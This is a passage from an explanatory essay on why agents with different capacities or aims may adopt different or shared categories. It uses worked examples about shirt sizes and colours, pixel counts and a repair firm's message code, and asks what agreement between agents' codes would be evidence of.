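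The best categories can also change completely when an agent gains a little capacity, even if its aims stay the same. Suppose a shop sells equal numbers of twelve kinds of shirt, one for each combination of three colours and four sizes. A clerk can send the warehouse one word per shirt and earns £10 for correctly naming its colour or £12 for correctly naming its size.

| Vocabulary | Average pay with three words | Average pay with four words |
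|---|---|---|
| colours only | £10 | £10 |
| sizes only | £9 | £12 |
| best mixture of colours and sizes | £8 | £10.50 |

The clerk should name colours when limited to three words, but should name sizes instead when allowed four. A shirt's colour reveals nothing about its size, so the two vocabularies have no information in common. *Natural Abstraction* proves that this can happen with any finite number of vocabulary sizes. Two agents with the same aims can therefore need unrelated categories because one has slightly more capacity.

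Agents agree more if their aims overlap. Suppose many agents look at pictures of four pixels, and each agent's reward for an action depends only on how many pixels are white. There are sixteen possible pictures but only five counts. A code that distinguishes the five counts is as good as complete information for all of these agents, even if their rewards differ. But if the code can have only three words, they may disagree again, because one agent may need to separate no white pixels from one, while another may need to separate three from four.

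Natural latents and shared aims are therefore different reasons for agents to use the same categories. In the earlier example, an agent that has to describe all ten strings needs the 1,000 common digits, but an agent whose reward depends only on the last digit of each string doesn't need them, however clear the pattern is.

### What would agreement be evidence of?

If many agents have a short codeword for the same feature, it is unlikely to be a quirk of one agent's code. In the two-pixel region, an efficient code chosen at random gives any particular feature a one-digit codeword with a probability of 1/7. If three agents' codes were chosen independently, the probability that some feature had a one-digit codeword in all three would be at most

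14 × (1/7)³ ≈ 0.04.

Finding such a feature would therefore be good evidence that something other than chance had shaped the codes. But the number of agents that agree is informative only if they acquired their codes separately, because if two of them had copied their codes from the third, all three would be certain to agree.

People aren't independent in this way, because they have similar eyes, learn words from one another and want many of the same things. Any of these could explain why most people find green simpler than grue.

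The need to communicate can also produce agreement. The repair firm's common code groups *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, but grouping *a* with *c* and *b* with *d* would also take 2 minutes per message. Both offices have to use the same code, but either code would work equally well. An observer who found everyone using the first code might think it reflected a fact about machines rather than a convention.

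If agents with different senses, histories and aims had never communicated but still had short codewords for the same feature, the case for a less arbitrary kind of simplicity would be stronger. It would suggest that something in their common environment made a short codeword for that feature useful to all of them. The feature would still not be natural in Lewis's sense, which doesn't depend on any agent. If the same agents moved to a place where the feature was rare or useless, they might all have reason to give it a longer codeword.
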